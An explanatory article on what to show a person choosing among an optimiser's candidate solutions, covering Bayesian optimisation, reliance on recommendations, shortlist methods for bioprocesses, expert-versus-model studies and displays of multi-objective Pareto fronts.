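# What to show a person choosing among a model's candidate solutions, and how the display affects the choice

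## What a person is shown when a model proposes and a person chooses

Computer models now propose solutions to many kinds of problems, including which experiment to run next, how to shape a part, what plan to follow and what text to write. Often the model proposes several solutions and a person picks one. Researchers in engineering, psychology and human-computer interaction study what that person sees while choosing and how it affects the choice.

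Suppose an engineer wants more product from each batch of a fermentation process. Eight settings control the process: temperature, acidity, stirring speed, air flow, sugar concentration, nitrogen concentration, feed rate and run length. An optimisation program has proposed four combinations of these settings, each a list of eight numbers. A batch takes two weeks, and the engineer has one free tank. Each combination is a candidate, meaning one complete solution that a model proposes. The four together are the candidate set, and the engineer is the decision-maker.

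The lists are hard to compare. Candidate 2 might run warmer than candidate 1, with a slower feed and less nitrogen, and the effect of each change depends on the others, so comparing the settings one at a time doesn't help much. The engineer probably also has more than one objective (a quantity to increase or decrease), such as yield and cost, and improving one tends to worsen the other. Nobody has run any of the four candidates, so any figure for their yield is a prediction.

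Eight settings is an ordinary number. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery Through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem as having 5 to 15 design variables, with each trial taking days to weeks and costing hundreds to thousands of dollars. One of its examples is a catalyst for splitting water in acid. Chemists want the catalyst to have a low overpotential (roughly, to waste little voltage) and to last. They can measure overpotential fairly quickly, but a durability test can run for hundreds of hours.

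### Where the candidates come from

For problems like these the program is often a Bayesian optimiser. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding good settings in few trials, and it repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate model to the results so far. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts how an untried candidate would perform.
2. Give each untried candidate an acquisition score, a number that combines its predicted performance with the uncertainty of the prediction.
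3. Test the candidate with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the history, the record of candidates already tried and what they achieved, and go back to step 1.

The loop usually starts from a few random or expert-chosen trials and stops when the budget runs out. Yu and colleagues compared the loop with random search on five scientific problems, mostly using a fitted model in place of laboratory experiments, and the loop did better on all five. For one catalyst, the lowest overpotential after 200 trials was 219 millivolts, compared with 245 for random search.

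An expert can take part at step 3. The program then offers several high-scoring candidates, and the expert either picks one or rejects them all and suggests something else. The argument for this is that much of what experts know is tacit or depends on circumstances, and is very hard to write into the model beforehand.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For each untried candidate, it gives a forecast consisting of a mean, which is the predicted result, and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. Both depend on the kernel, a similarity function that determines how strongly a result at one combination of settings affects the forecast for another.

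With a single past trial and no measurement noise, the arithmetic is short. Suppose the model starts out expecting a yield of 50% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the first batch then yields 70%. Write r for the correlation that the kernel assigns between that batch and a new candidate. The forecast for the new candidate is:

mean = 50 + r × (70 − 50)

standard deviation = 10 × √(1 − r²)

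A candidate very like the first batch (r = 0.9) gets a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 4.4, while a very different one (r = 0.1) gets 52 and 9.9. With more trials, the same calculation uses matrices, but the forecasts behave similarly. They are narrow near past trials, and farther away they widen and return towards the starting guess.

One common acquisition score, the upper confidence bound, is the mean plus β times the standard deviation, where the user sets β. With β at 2, the similar candidate scores about 77 and the different one about 72. With β at 4, the scores are about 85 and 92, so the different candidate ranks first even though its predicted yield is 16 points lower. It ranks first because its result is so uncertain that it might turn out very well, and testing it would give the model more information. (Expected improvement, another popular score, averages the amount by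 which a candidate might beat the best result so far, counting a shortfall as zero.) An engineer who reads an acquisition score as a prediction of yield will therefore sometimes be badly wrong.

With two objectives there may be no single best candidate to find. Say three candidates have these forecasts:

| Candidate | Yield | Cost per batch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $1,000 |
| B | 70% | $600 |
| C | 68% | $800 |

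B is better than C on both objectives, so B dominates C. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so they form the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. Comparing the numbers is enough to rule out C, but choosing between A and B depends on what ten points of yield are worth to the engineer. Even ruling out C is a little risky when the yields are forecasts. If each has a standard deviation of 5 points, C could easily turn out to yield more than B, and then it belongs on the front too.

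### What the display can carry

The engineer's screen can hold seven kinds of information, alone or in combination:

- parameter values, the eight numbers themselves
- a picture, such as a drawing of a part or a chart of the settings
- a forecast, with or without its uncertainty
- an acquisition score
- history, for instance the most similar past batches and their yields
- an explanation of why the model rates a candidate as it does
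- a recommendation, with one candidate marked as the model's choice

The simplest display shows only parameter values. In Yu and colleagues' sample program for this kind of choice, the computer prints five candidates as rows of settings, and the expert types the number of one row. The optimiser has already fitted a surrogate model, but the program doesn't print its predictions. This has some merit, because the expert is there to supply knowledge that is missing from the model. But the expert can't tell whether the model predicts a good result for a strange-looking row or whether its prediction there is very uncertain.

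Adding the rest takes reading time and may draw the expert towards the model's opinion, which the expert was supposed to check. Whether an addition is worth including depends on how it affects the choice, which researchers measure in several ways.

### What counts as a good choice

Regret is the value of the best available candidate minus the value of the one chosen. If the four batches would have yielded 74, 71, 66 and 52%, picking the second gives a regret of 3 percentage points and picking the last gives a regret of 22. The share of people who pick the best candidate is a cruder measure, because both of those picks count equally as failures. Both measures require knowing how the unchosen candidates would have done, so the experimenter needs a simulated process or a problem with a known answer.

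Yu and colleagues instead define regret against the best settings anywhere in the design space and sum it over a run of trials. A person who chooses perfectly from a poor candidate set can still have high regret by this definition. Regret on a single choice, however, unfairly penalizes someone who is exploring on purpose, because a low-yield batch may be worth running early on to improve the surrogate.

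When the display includes a recommendation, how the person responds to it also matters. Over-reliance means following the model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means refusing it when it is right. Correct rejection means turning down a recommended candidate when another is better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured such behaviour. The measure closest to correct rejection is relative self-reliance, which is the share of cases in which a person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where they start out right and then get wrong advice. Measuring it requires recording the person's choice before and after the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments used a similar procedure.

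Definitions of over-reliance differ, so rates from two experiments may not be comparable. Suppose a person's initial answer is wrong, the model recommends the same wrong answer, and the person keeps it. An older definition counts this as over-reliance. A newer one excludes it because the person and the model may have made the same mistake independently.

Eight of the experiments also reported agreement, the share of choices that match the model's. Raees and Papangelis point out that agreement alone doesn't show whether the person was right to agree. The made-up figures below show how much agreement can differ from the share of choices that are right. A person makes 100 choices, each between two candidates, and the model recommends the better one 70 times. One display marks the recommended candidate with an asterisk. The other adds a confident paragraph in its favour.

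| | Asterisk only | Asterisk and paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice when it is right (70 choices) | 56 | 66 |
| Follows the advice when it is wrong (30 choices) | 9 | 19 |
| Correctly rejects the advice (30 choices) | 21 | 11 |
| Agreement with the model (100 choices) | 65 | 85 |
| Picks the better candidate (100 choices) | 77 | 77 |

With the paragraph, the person follows good advice ten more times and bad advice ten more times, so agreement rises by 20 points but the number of good choices stays the same. A company that tracked only agreement would call the second display a success. The two displays might still differ in regret, if the new mistakes are worse than the old ones.

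These measures come from experiments somewhat unlike the engineer's situation. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were crowd workers or other novices, and the tasks mostly had a fixed right answer. An engineer choosing among four untested batches has no known right answer to check against, and knows far more about fermentation than a crowd worker is likely to know about the assigned task.

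Some researchers test how well people read a forecast rather than how well they choose, assuming that people who read it well will choose well. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (Oral, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption in two experiments with 601 participants in all. It defines a judgement as an assessment of the evidence, and a decision as a choice among alternatives that gives up the ones not taken and leaves the chooser responsible for the outcome. Some participants did judgement tasks and others made the matching decisions, using the same charts of uncertain outcomes. The first experiment was inconclusive. In the second, decisions were more accurate than judgements, which the researchers had not expected, though the effects were not large.

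An earlier study that Oral and colleagues describe found the opposite. Participants picked a house from a chart of price and size, and any house was a correct answer if no other was better on both. People told they were buying for themselves did worse than people told they were estate agents advising a client, although both groups knew the rule. The direction of the gap is therefore unclear, but it seems unsafe to assume that people who read a chart well will also choose well from it.

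The time and effort of choosing also matter. Half an hour of study is short compared with a two-week batch, but far too long for a choice that someone makes fifty times a day. Experimenters can time the choice, and in five of the experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, participants rated how mentally demanding the task was.

### Why selection matters now

AI has made ideas easier to produce, but testing them has not sped up as much. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined records of about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of scientists. The scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

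Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 scientists. 41% said their backlog had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. These figures may overstate the trend, because the scientists came from online panels that could contain an unusual number of heavy AI users.

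In an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, but suspects that many are worth considering. If so, a laboratory with limited capacity has to choose which ones to test. Codreanu suggests scoring them on criteria such as feasibility, novelty and expected value. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give feasibility relative to value when one hypothesis is easy to test but incremental and another is expensive, uncertain and possibly much more important. This is the same kind of choice as the one between A and B, with laboratory time in place of dollars.

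Scientists also ask models for candidates. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that scientists exploring research directions often ask it what to investigate. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

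There are four main views on what to show the person choosing. One is to show a few clearly different candidates, each with its forecast and some past results, as Savage and del Rio Chanona did for a bioprocess. Another is to show the whole Pareto front, so that the person can see what they would give up for each gain before choosing. A third is to have the model recommend one candidate and show its reasoning, which researchers have tested in experiments on choosing between plans. The fourth is to give the reasons for and against each candidate, without a recommendation, and let the person weigh them.

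## The case for a few distinct candidates with forecasts and past results

The case for a short list rests on two ideas. The first is that people choose better among a few separate options than along a continuous scale. An engineer may not know whether 31 or 34 degrees is better, but still have a fair sense of which of four complete recipes will work. The second is that engineers and chemists know things about a process that aren't in the past results, which are the surrogate model's only source of information. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) built a method on these ideas in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, but they treat the first as a hypothesis and don't test it.

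An expert can also say at the start where good settings probably lie, and the optimiser can then raise the acquisition scores in that region. Savage and del Rio Chanona object that the expert then gives input only once and isn't guaranteed any influence over which candidates get tested. They also cite earlier work in which this approach was too sensitive to a bad guess. In their method, the expert chooses from a short list at every round. The expert can do this quickly and remotely, and a person remains accountable for each experiment.

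For each candidate, the screen shows the parameter values, the acquisition score and a forecast with its uncertainty. It also lists some past results. The forecast appears alongside the score so that experts can apply their own standard. For example, someone who will have to defend the final settings might prefer to test an uncertain region first, even if its score is slightly lower.

### How the algorithm builds the set

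A short list can fail in two ways. If the four candidates are nearly the same, there is nothing to choose between, and if they are as different as possible, some of them will probably be poor. The algorithm looks for a compromise:

1. Find the candidate with the highest acquisition score, as an ordinary optimiser would.
2. Search through possible groups of alternatives, with three in each group if the screen will show four candidates. For each group, add up the acquisition scores, and measure how distinct the three are from one another and from the top-scoring candidate.
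3. Keep the groups that no other group beats on both measures. These form a Pareto front, with total score on one axis and distinctness on the other.
4. Take the group at the knee of the front, where gaining more of one measure starts to cost a lot of the other.
5. Add the top-scoring candidate, show all four, and test the one that the expert picks.

Suppose three groups on the front have total scores of 9.8, 9.3 and 6.0, and distinctness of 0.02, 0.70 and 0.95. The second group is the knee, because moving to it from the first lowers the score by only 0.5 and raises distinctness by 0.68, while moving from it to the third lowers the score by 3.3 and raises distinctness by only 0.25.

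The measure of distinctness is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The matrix has a row and a column for each candidate, and each entry is the covariance that the kernel assigns to a pair. If every candidate has a variance of 1, the entries are simply correlations. For two candidates with correlation r, the determinant is:

1 − r²

The same expression, 1 − r², appeared in the forecast for the fermentation batches. It is the share of the variance in the second candidate's forecast that would remain after a noise-free test of the first. At r = 0.9 the determinant is 0.19, and at r = 0.1 it is 0.99. With more candidates, the determinant is the share left in the second after testing the first, times the share left in the third after testing the first two, and so on. If one candidate duplicates another, its share is zero, and so is the determinant.

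For three candidates the formula is:

determinant = 1 + 2 × r₁₂ × r₁₃ × r₂₃ − r₁₂² − r₁₃² − r₂₃²

Here are two made-up sets:

| Set | r₁₂ | r₁₃ | r₂₃ | Average correlation | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two near-duplicates and one unrelated candidate | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Three moderately similar candidates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first set is more varied by average correlation, but it really offers only two options. The determinant ranks the second set far higher, which is what a person choosing from the set would want.

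Distinctness here still depends on the kernel. Two recipes can be far apart by the kernel's measure but look the same to an engineer who knows that the setting they differ in hardly matters. The matrix also covers only the candidates on the screen, so a candidate can differ from the other three and still nearly repeat a past trial. The acquisition score should discourage such repeats, because uncertainty is usually low near a past trial, but that depends on how the surrogate model has been fitted.

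Step 5 adds the top-scoring candidate to the group. Without this step, when one experiment is clearly the best, a group chosen for both score and distinctness may include candidates on either side of the peak but none at it. The step also lets an expert with no opinion fall back on ordinary Bayesian optimisation by always picking the candidate with the highest score.

### A printed example

Savage and del Rio Chanona print one of the screens from their bioprocess task. The process is a simulation in which the cyanobacterium *Arthrospira platensis* makes phycocyanin, a blue pigment, over 200 hours. Light intensity and nitrogen feed rate each take one value in each of four 50-hour periods, which gives eight settings. The objective is the amount of pigment per litre at the end. The screen offers four candidates:

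| Candidate | Acquisition score | Forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.859 | 0.0229 | 0.0271 |
| 2 | 4.859 | 0.0208 | 0.0272 |
| 3 | 4.859 | 0.0208 | 0.0272 |
| 4 | 4.859 | 0.0208 | 0.0272 |

All four candidates have the same score, so an expert who wants to fall back on the optimiser's top-ranked candidate can't identify it. The forecasts for candidates 2, 3 and 4 are identical to seven decimal places, although their recipes are very different. Candidate 3 begins with bright light and little nitrogen, while candidate 4 begins with dim light and plenty of nitrogen.

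As in the fermentation example, a Gaussian process's forecasts far from any past trial return to the starting guess and its original standard deviation. Candidates 2, 3 and 4 appear to be that far away, so the screen shows the same starting guess for all three.

In this kind of model, the starting guess is often a constant learned from the data. Here it is close to 0.0206, the average of the five past results on the screen. The forecast for the three unexplored recipes is therefore about the same as a typical trial's result, but so uncertain that one standard deviation below it is a negative amount of pigment.

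The history is more useful. One of the five past trials looks very like candidate 1:

| | Light in each period | Nitrogen feed in each period | Pigment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trial | 198, 90, 351, 310 | 31.3, 14.4, 32.9, 37.3 | 0.0307 (measured) |
| Candidate 1 | 200, 88, 350, 317 | 31.4, 14.5, 32.2, 36.3 | 0.0229 (forecast) |

Candidate 1 differs from the past trial by no more than 2.5% of the permitted range in any setting, and that trial gave the best result of the five. An engineer who noticed the match and knew the process is repeatable would expect candidate 1 to yield about 0.031, a third more than its forecast. The surrogate's forecast is only about a fifth of the way from the starting guess to the nearby result. The fitted model may treat most of that result as noise, or its correlations may fall off very steeply with distance.

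The engineer might still prefer one of the others. Candidate 1 would probably give a good yield but little new information, while candidates 2 to 4 are riskier and would give the model data about new regions. It is sensible to ask a person to make this choice, but they have to discover the trade-off by comparing four rows of settings with five rows of past trials, across eight columns. Printing the closest past trial and its result beside each candidate would make the comparison much easier. Participants could also open pictures of the light and nitrogen profiles, which might have helped them spot the match.

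### Simulated choosers

Savage and del Rio Chanona ran the method with simulated decision-makers before involving people. The "expert" always picks the candidate with the best true value, and the "adversarial" chooser always picks the worst. The "trusting" chooser picks the candidate with the highest acquisition score, which is the same as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. A fourth type picks the best candidate with probability p and otherwise picks at random. The researchers treat p = 25% as blind guessing when there are four candidates.

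The choosers worked on mathematical test functions for 48 rounds, starting from eight trials spread over the design space. The researchers added measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0, 5 or 10% of each function's range. For functions of two variables drawn at random from a Gaussian process, the accuracy that a chooser needed was as follows:

| Noise | Accuracy needed when choosing among four |
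|---|---|
| 0% | 75% to beat ordinary optimisation |
| 5% | 25% to match it, the same as guessing |
| 10% | guessing already beats it |

With three variables, choosers needed less accuracy at every noise level. In a separate comparison of functions with 2, 5 and 10 variables, the perfect expert's lead over ordinary optimisation shrank as the number of variables grew, but anyone who did better than guessing still beat ordinary optimisation.

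Savage and del Rio Chanona conclude that the method is most competitive on noisy problems, and suggest that experts can mentally separate signal from noise. But simulated guessers, who couldn't do this, still matched or beat ordinary optimisation at the higher noise levels. They also beat it on a two-variable function with no noise and on a five-variable function with many local peaks. In these cases the benefit seems to come from the variety of the set, because random picks from it make the search explore more. To show that a person's knowledge helped, the person would therefore have to beat random picks from the same sets, not just ordinary optimisation.

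The simulated mistakes are also less harmful than real ones. A chooser who is right with probability p makes unrelated errors, which help explore the design space, whereas a person with a mistaken theory makes the same error every time. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) comes closer to testing such repeated errors. Its experiment used four language models as the expert and varied the written knowledge of physics they received, with 24 queries about pairs of designs in each condition. Accurate, complete knowledge improved the search. Accurate but coarse knowledge made it about 20% worse than the same kind of optimiser without a language model, and deliberately reversed knowledge did similar damage. This held for all four models. Coarse knowledge, applied consistently, can apparently do more harm than guessing does in Savage and del Rio Chanona's simulations, although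 the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

In *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, Stricker, Helleckes, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2026) simulated choosers on another eight-setting bioprocess, with candidates from a Pareto front of predicted yield and uncertainty. After 30 rounds, the chooser who always took the truly worst candidate had a poor best result. But the surrogate model had learned enough from those trials to identify untested high-yielding recipes, with the same uncertainty as in the perfect expert's run. Someone who picks badly for a while could therefore recover by handing the last few trials to the optimiser. The study used no real participants and leaves a controlled comparison with automatic optimisation to future work.

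Savage and del Rio Chanona tested sets of three to six alternatives on one two-variable function. The search generally became faster with more alternatives, except with the adversarial chooser, which did slightly worse. The choosers were simulated, with access to the true values and no fatigue, so these results don't show how many candidates a person can compare.

### Six engineers

Six postgraduates in chemical engineering then used the method on two tasks, the pigment process and the design of a coiled tube reactor. The reactor had five settings: the amplitude and frequency of the pulses that drive the fluid, the fluid's flow speed, and the pitch and radius of the coil. In a good design, the fluid mixes little along the length of the tube. Simulating one design takes about an hour, so the researchers simulated 75, fitted a Gaussian process to the results and used its predictions in place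 of the real reactor.

Each participant could choose up to eight starting trials and then made choices over 32 rounds. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary Bayesian optimisation 32 times on each task. On average, the participants did better on both tasks. In the reactor task they stayed ahead throughout, but their lead shrank over time.

In the pigment task, a significant part of the gain came from the starting trials. Participants mostly began with simple rules, such as constant light or a nitrogen feed that rises or falls steadily, and these recipes did better than random ones. This is good evidence that the participants knew something useful, but they expressed it before seeing any candidates.

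The experiment also can't show which parts of the display mattered, because no condition varied it. The forecasts, the history, or the pictures may have helped, or a bare list of settings might have worked as well. The experiment also didn't include random picks from the same candidate sets, a comparison that the simulations make necessary. A better test would give everyone the same starting trials and then compare the full display, a display without forecasts, a display without history, and random picks. With only six participants, even that design would detect only large differences.

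The participants' comments may be more informative than their scores. One remarked, "I wish I could say that I don't like any of the solutions." Another asked not to see a particular candidate again. Participants could neither reject all the candidates nor dismiss one, and unwanted candidates kept coming back. If nobody tests a candidate, the surrogate gets no new result for it, so its score tends to stay high and the algorithm offers it again. One participant picked a candidate they expected to be bad to make it go away. In the fermentation example, testing such a candidate would occupy the tank for two weeks.

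Savage and del Rio Chanona's method lets experts enter their own recipe when they like none of the candidates, but the researchers switched this off for the experiment. They also chose not to feed rejections into the model, because a mistaken rejection might steer the search away from the best settings. That is a fair objection to banning a region permanently, but a much weaker one to a "none of these" button that discards the current four candidates and asks for others without changing the surrogate.

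Later methods differ in whether a person can reject every candidate. The general procedure that Yu and colleagues describe allows this, but their sample program keeps asking until the user types a number from the list. In Stricker and colleagues' method, the expert sets minimum values for measures such as predicted yield and the probability that the product is pure enough, and the program removes any candidate that falls short. If none is left, the expert can relax the minimums or stop the search. In one worked example, only three candidates pass, and the expert runs three reactors instead of the planned five. Besides preventing bad trials, rejecting candidates can help a laboratory recognize when further trials aren't worth running.

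Another participant chose a candidate to see more profiles of that type. Like the one who wanted to clear away a bad recipe, this participant was thinking several rounds ahead, whereas the usual acquisition scores rate only the next trial. According to Yu and colleagues, looking further ahead is usually not worth the computation, but it can help when very few trials are possible. In those cases, people may be able to contribute by planning ahead, apart from anything they know about the process.

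### What the person adds, and when

The best-known evidence that experts know more than the optimiser comes from chip manufacturing. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players had to find settings for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Each recipe had 11 settings and cost a notional $1,000 to test, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. The players were three senior engineers, three junior engineers, three people without relevant experience, and three kinds of Bayesian optimiser that started with no knowledge of the process.

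The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. The optimisers made 300 attempts on their own, and only 13 cost less than that. The researchers let one expensive run continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

They then gave the expert's data to the optimisers at five points in the expert's run. After the earliest handover, most runs still cost more than the expert working alone. The third point was the best. With the strongest optimiser, the median total cost there was $52,000, about half the expert's. Later handovers cost more, because the expert's extra trials cost money and no longer helped the optimiser much. Engineers made rapid progress at first, then struggled to meet all the requirements at once. In 95% of their recipes, they changed only one or two settings at a time.

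*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a study by Shields and colleagues in which fifty expert chemists and an optimiser each tried to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser had overtaken them on average.

These results support the claim that people have useful knowledge, and the shrinking lead in the reactor task is consistent with it. They are weaker evidence that a display of candidates is the right way to collect that knowledge. In Kanarik and colleagues' game, the engineers invented their own recipes instead of picking from a displayed set. The expert also narrowed the range of settings before handing over to the optimiser. This made a random recipe 90 times more likely to meet the target, raising the chance from 0.003% to 0.27%. An optimiser can take a range or a set of starting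 trials from the expert once, at the beginning, without ever displaying candidates.

On the other hand, choosing from a set might reduce the difficulties the engineers had late in the task. If these arose because the engineers changed only one or two settings at a time, an optimiser could propose changes to all the settings at once and leave the engineers to judge the results. The six postgraduates' shrinking lead isn't conclusive evidence for this, because a lead also shrinks when both sides approach the best possible design.

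A successor method, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026), still lets the expert choose but reduces the expert's influence over time. Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues designed it with physicists who fire lasers at fuel pellets, usually 5 to 10 times a day on only a few days a year. The experts first compare pairs of possible laser pulses, and a second model learns their preferences. In each round they then see two candidates. One has the best acquisition score based on the data alone, and the other has the best score when the learned preferences are included. Each comes with a forecast, its uncertainty, the score and an explanation of which settings influenced these numbers.

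When the two models are combined, the weight on the expert's preferences is:

weight = s² ÷ (s² + e² + γt²s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the data-based forecast, e is that of the preference model, t is the number of the round, and γ sets how fast the influence fades. If s and e are both 1 and γ is 0.1, the expert's weight is 50% at the start, 22% after 5 rounds and 8% after 10. By then the two candidates will often be much alike, and the expert has little left to decide. That suits Kanarik and colleagues' findings, but it makes the display matter mainly in the first few rounds. It also fixes the fading in advance, and Kanarik and colleagues leave open how to identify the best moment for a handover ahead of time.

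Savage and del Rio Chanona could reply that putting expertise into the model carries its own risks. *When Less is More* (Weichert, Ernis and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to design a plastic with recycled content from four ingredients. In 25 experiments, engineers had found two mixtures that met every requirement. The researchers expected an optimiser to do at least as well, and gave its surrogate model extra information from past experiments and the ingredients' data sheets. The model then had 11 inputs and only 50 past mixtures to learn from. The first run failed to propose anything, and two repaired versions each met the requirement for impact strength only once. When the researchers went back to using only the four ingredient proportions, the optimiser found more acceptable mixtures than the engineers had. All these runs used a fitted model in place of real plastic. They show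 that good information can make a small model worse, which is a reason to leave some of it out and let engineers use it when they choose among the candidates.

The other premise to test is that the model lacks the knowledge. The optimisers in the chip game started with none, but a language model starts with a great deal of published science. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared language models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. Each expert or model designed experiments, and the same coding program carried them out, so that programming skill didn't count. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models were compared with the best of them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. Among leading models,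 this efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

In this field, the best model already designs experiments more efficiently than strong experts do. Nobody in the study chose among the model's proposals, though, so a person doing that might still add something. The problems also had unusually quick and clear feedback, with scoring that typically took under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two earlier models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. A fermentation batch also gives a clear result, but only after two weeks. Models probably have less of an advantage where they can't learn from dozens of quick trials.

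*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a smaller comparison, but closer to picking from a set. It asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The standard in *TASTE* is expert opinion, rather than how well the experiments turned out, as in *TasteVal*, so a model could score badly by disagreeing with researchers who are wrong.

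*TasteVal* also hints at where people might still help. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The models were worse at this, and one of the best of them, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Savage and del Rio Chanona expected experts to bring this skill to noisy problems, but their screen gives experts little chance to use it, because it lists one result for each past trial and no repeats. If a laboratory has run the same recipe more than once, the screen should show the spread of those results next to the forecast.

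## The case for showing the whole range of trade-offs

The case for showing the whole Pareto front is that people often find out what they want by seeing what is possible. A list of four candidates is quick to read, but whoever picks the four makes part of the choice for the person reading it.

Take candidates A and B from the fermentation example and add two more:

| Candidate | Yield | Cost per batch | Cost of each extra point of yield |
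|---|---|---|---|
| D | 55% | $450 | |
| B | 70% | $600 | $10 |
| E | 76% | $780 | $30 |
| A | 80% | $1,000 | $55 |

None of these dominates another. To rank them by a single number, a program needs a price per point of yield. It would put D first at a price below $10, B between $10 and $30, E between $30 and $55, and A above $55. An engineer who had to name the price in advance would probably guess. With the table in view, the engineer can decide whether the last four points of yield are worth $220, which is much easier.

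Shortlists contain judgements like this even when nobody intends them to. Savage and del Rio Chanona's algorithm gives up some acquisition score for variety and chooses the group of candidates at the knee of the Pareto front. That choice is reasonable, but the expert never sees the other groups.

### Preferences that form during the choice

In 1999 the engineer Richard Balling named this way of working "design by shopping". People shopping for a house usually look at several before they know how much they would pay for another bedroom, and engineers can look over designs in the same way. Cibulski (2024), in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*, similarly describes preferences as something people form gradually, as they choose. If that is right, a questionnaire can't collect these preferences beforehand, because they don't exist yet.

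A program can ask for a person's preferences before, during or after the search, according to *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for helping people choose among optimisation results. If the program asks before the search, it can sometimes combine the objectives into one score and return a single answer. If it asks afterwards, it computes the Pareto front first and the person picks from it. In interactive multi-objective optimisation, the program asks during the search. The person might look at a few candidates and ask for something cheaper, and the program then searches for cheaper ones. This avoids computing parts of the front that nobody wants, but someone who narrows the search early may never see the other trade-offs available.

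Osika and colleagues argue for asking people about their preferences during or after the search, citing psychological research in which preferences depended on context and often formed only when people had to choose. They also point out that a single combined score is hard to revise, because someone has to rebuild the formula if a new objective turns up.

The main example is the Nile, where Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam could reduce the flow of water to Sudan and Egypt. The objectives include smaller water shortages in Egypt and Sudan and more hydropower in Egypt and Ethiopia. Each candidate is a schedule of monthly releases from four reservoirs over 20 years, or 960 releases in all. An analyst who weighted the objectives and presented the best three schedules would already have decided how much Egyptian water a unit of Ethiopian electricity is worth. A hidden judgement like this may cost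 some money in the design of a fermentation tank, but here the analyst would be settling a dispute between countries.

With five objectives, the front can contain hundreds of candidates, and Osika and colleagues warn that three or four objectives are enough to overwhelm people. The case for showing the whole front therefore depends on finding a display that people can read.

### Drawing more than two objectives

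Two objectives fit on one scatter plot, with a dot for each candidate. For three or more objectives, a scatter-plot matrix has a panel for every pair. With m objectives there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so four objectives need 6 panels and eight need 28.

Each two-objective panel is easy to read, but combining the panels is hard. Suppose one candidate scores 5 on each of three objectives, where lower is better, and three others score (4, 4, 9), (4, 9, 4) and (9, 4, 4). In every panel, one of the others beats the balanced candidate on both objectives shown, so it looks like a poor choice each time. But none of them beats it on all three objectives, so it belongs on the Pareto front, and many people would prefer it to the lopsided ones.

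Parallel coordinates avoid splitting a candidate up. The chart has one vertical axis for each objective, side by side, and each candidate is a line that crosses every axis at its value there. Li, Zhen and Yao (2017), in *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates*, illustrate this with three candidates and four objectives, all to be minimised:

| Candidate | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
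|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 15 | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| b | 10 | 18 | 2 | 30 |
| c | 20 | 5 | 32 | 20 |

If all four axes use the same scale, with low values at the bottom, the line for a starts at 15, climbs to 31, drops to 20 and climbs to 50. The line for b has the same zigzag shape but stays below a's throughout, with values of 10, 18, 2 and 30. Lower is better, so b dominates a, and the engineer can discard a.

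The line for c zigzags the other way. It starts at 20, above b, then falls to 5, rises to 32 and falls to 20, crossing b's line between each pair of neighbouring axes. A crossing means the candidate that is better on one axis is worse on the next. Neither b nor c dominates the other, so choosing either one means accepting a worse value on some axes.

With many candidates, the crossings show how strongly two neighbouring objectives conflict. If no lines cross, candidates that do better on one objective also do better on the other, and if every pair of lines crosses, the two objectives rank the candidates in opposite orders. Li and colleagues also show that the position of the crossings can reveal how much of one objective is lost for each point gained on the other. On equal scales, if each point gained on the first objective means losing one point on the second, all the lines meet midway between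 the axes. If it means losing three, they meet a quarter of the way from the first axis to the second.

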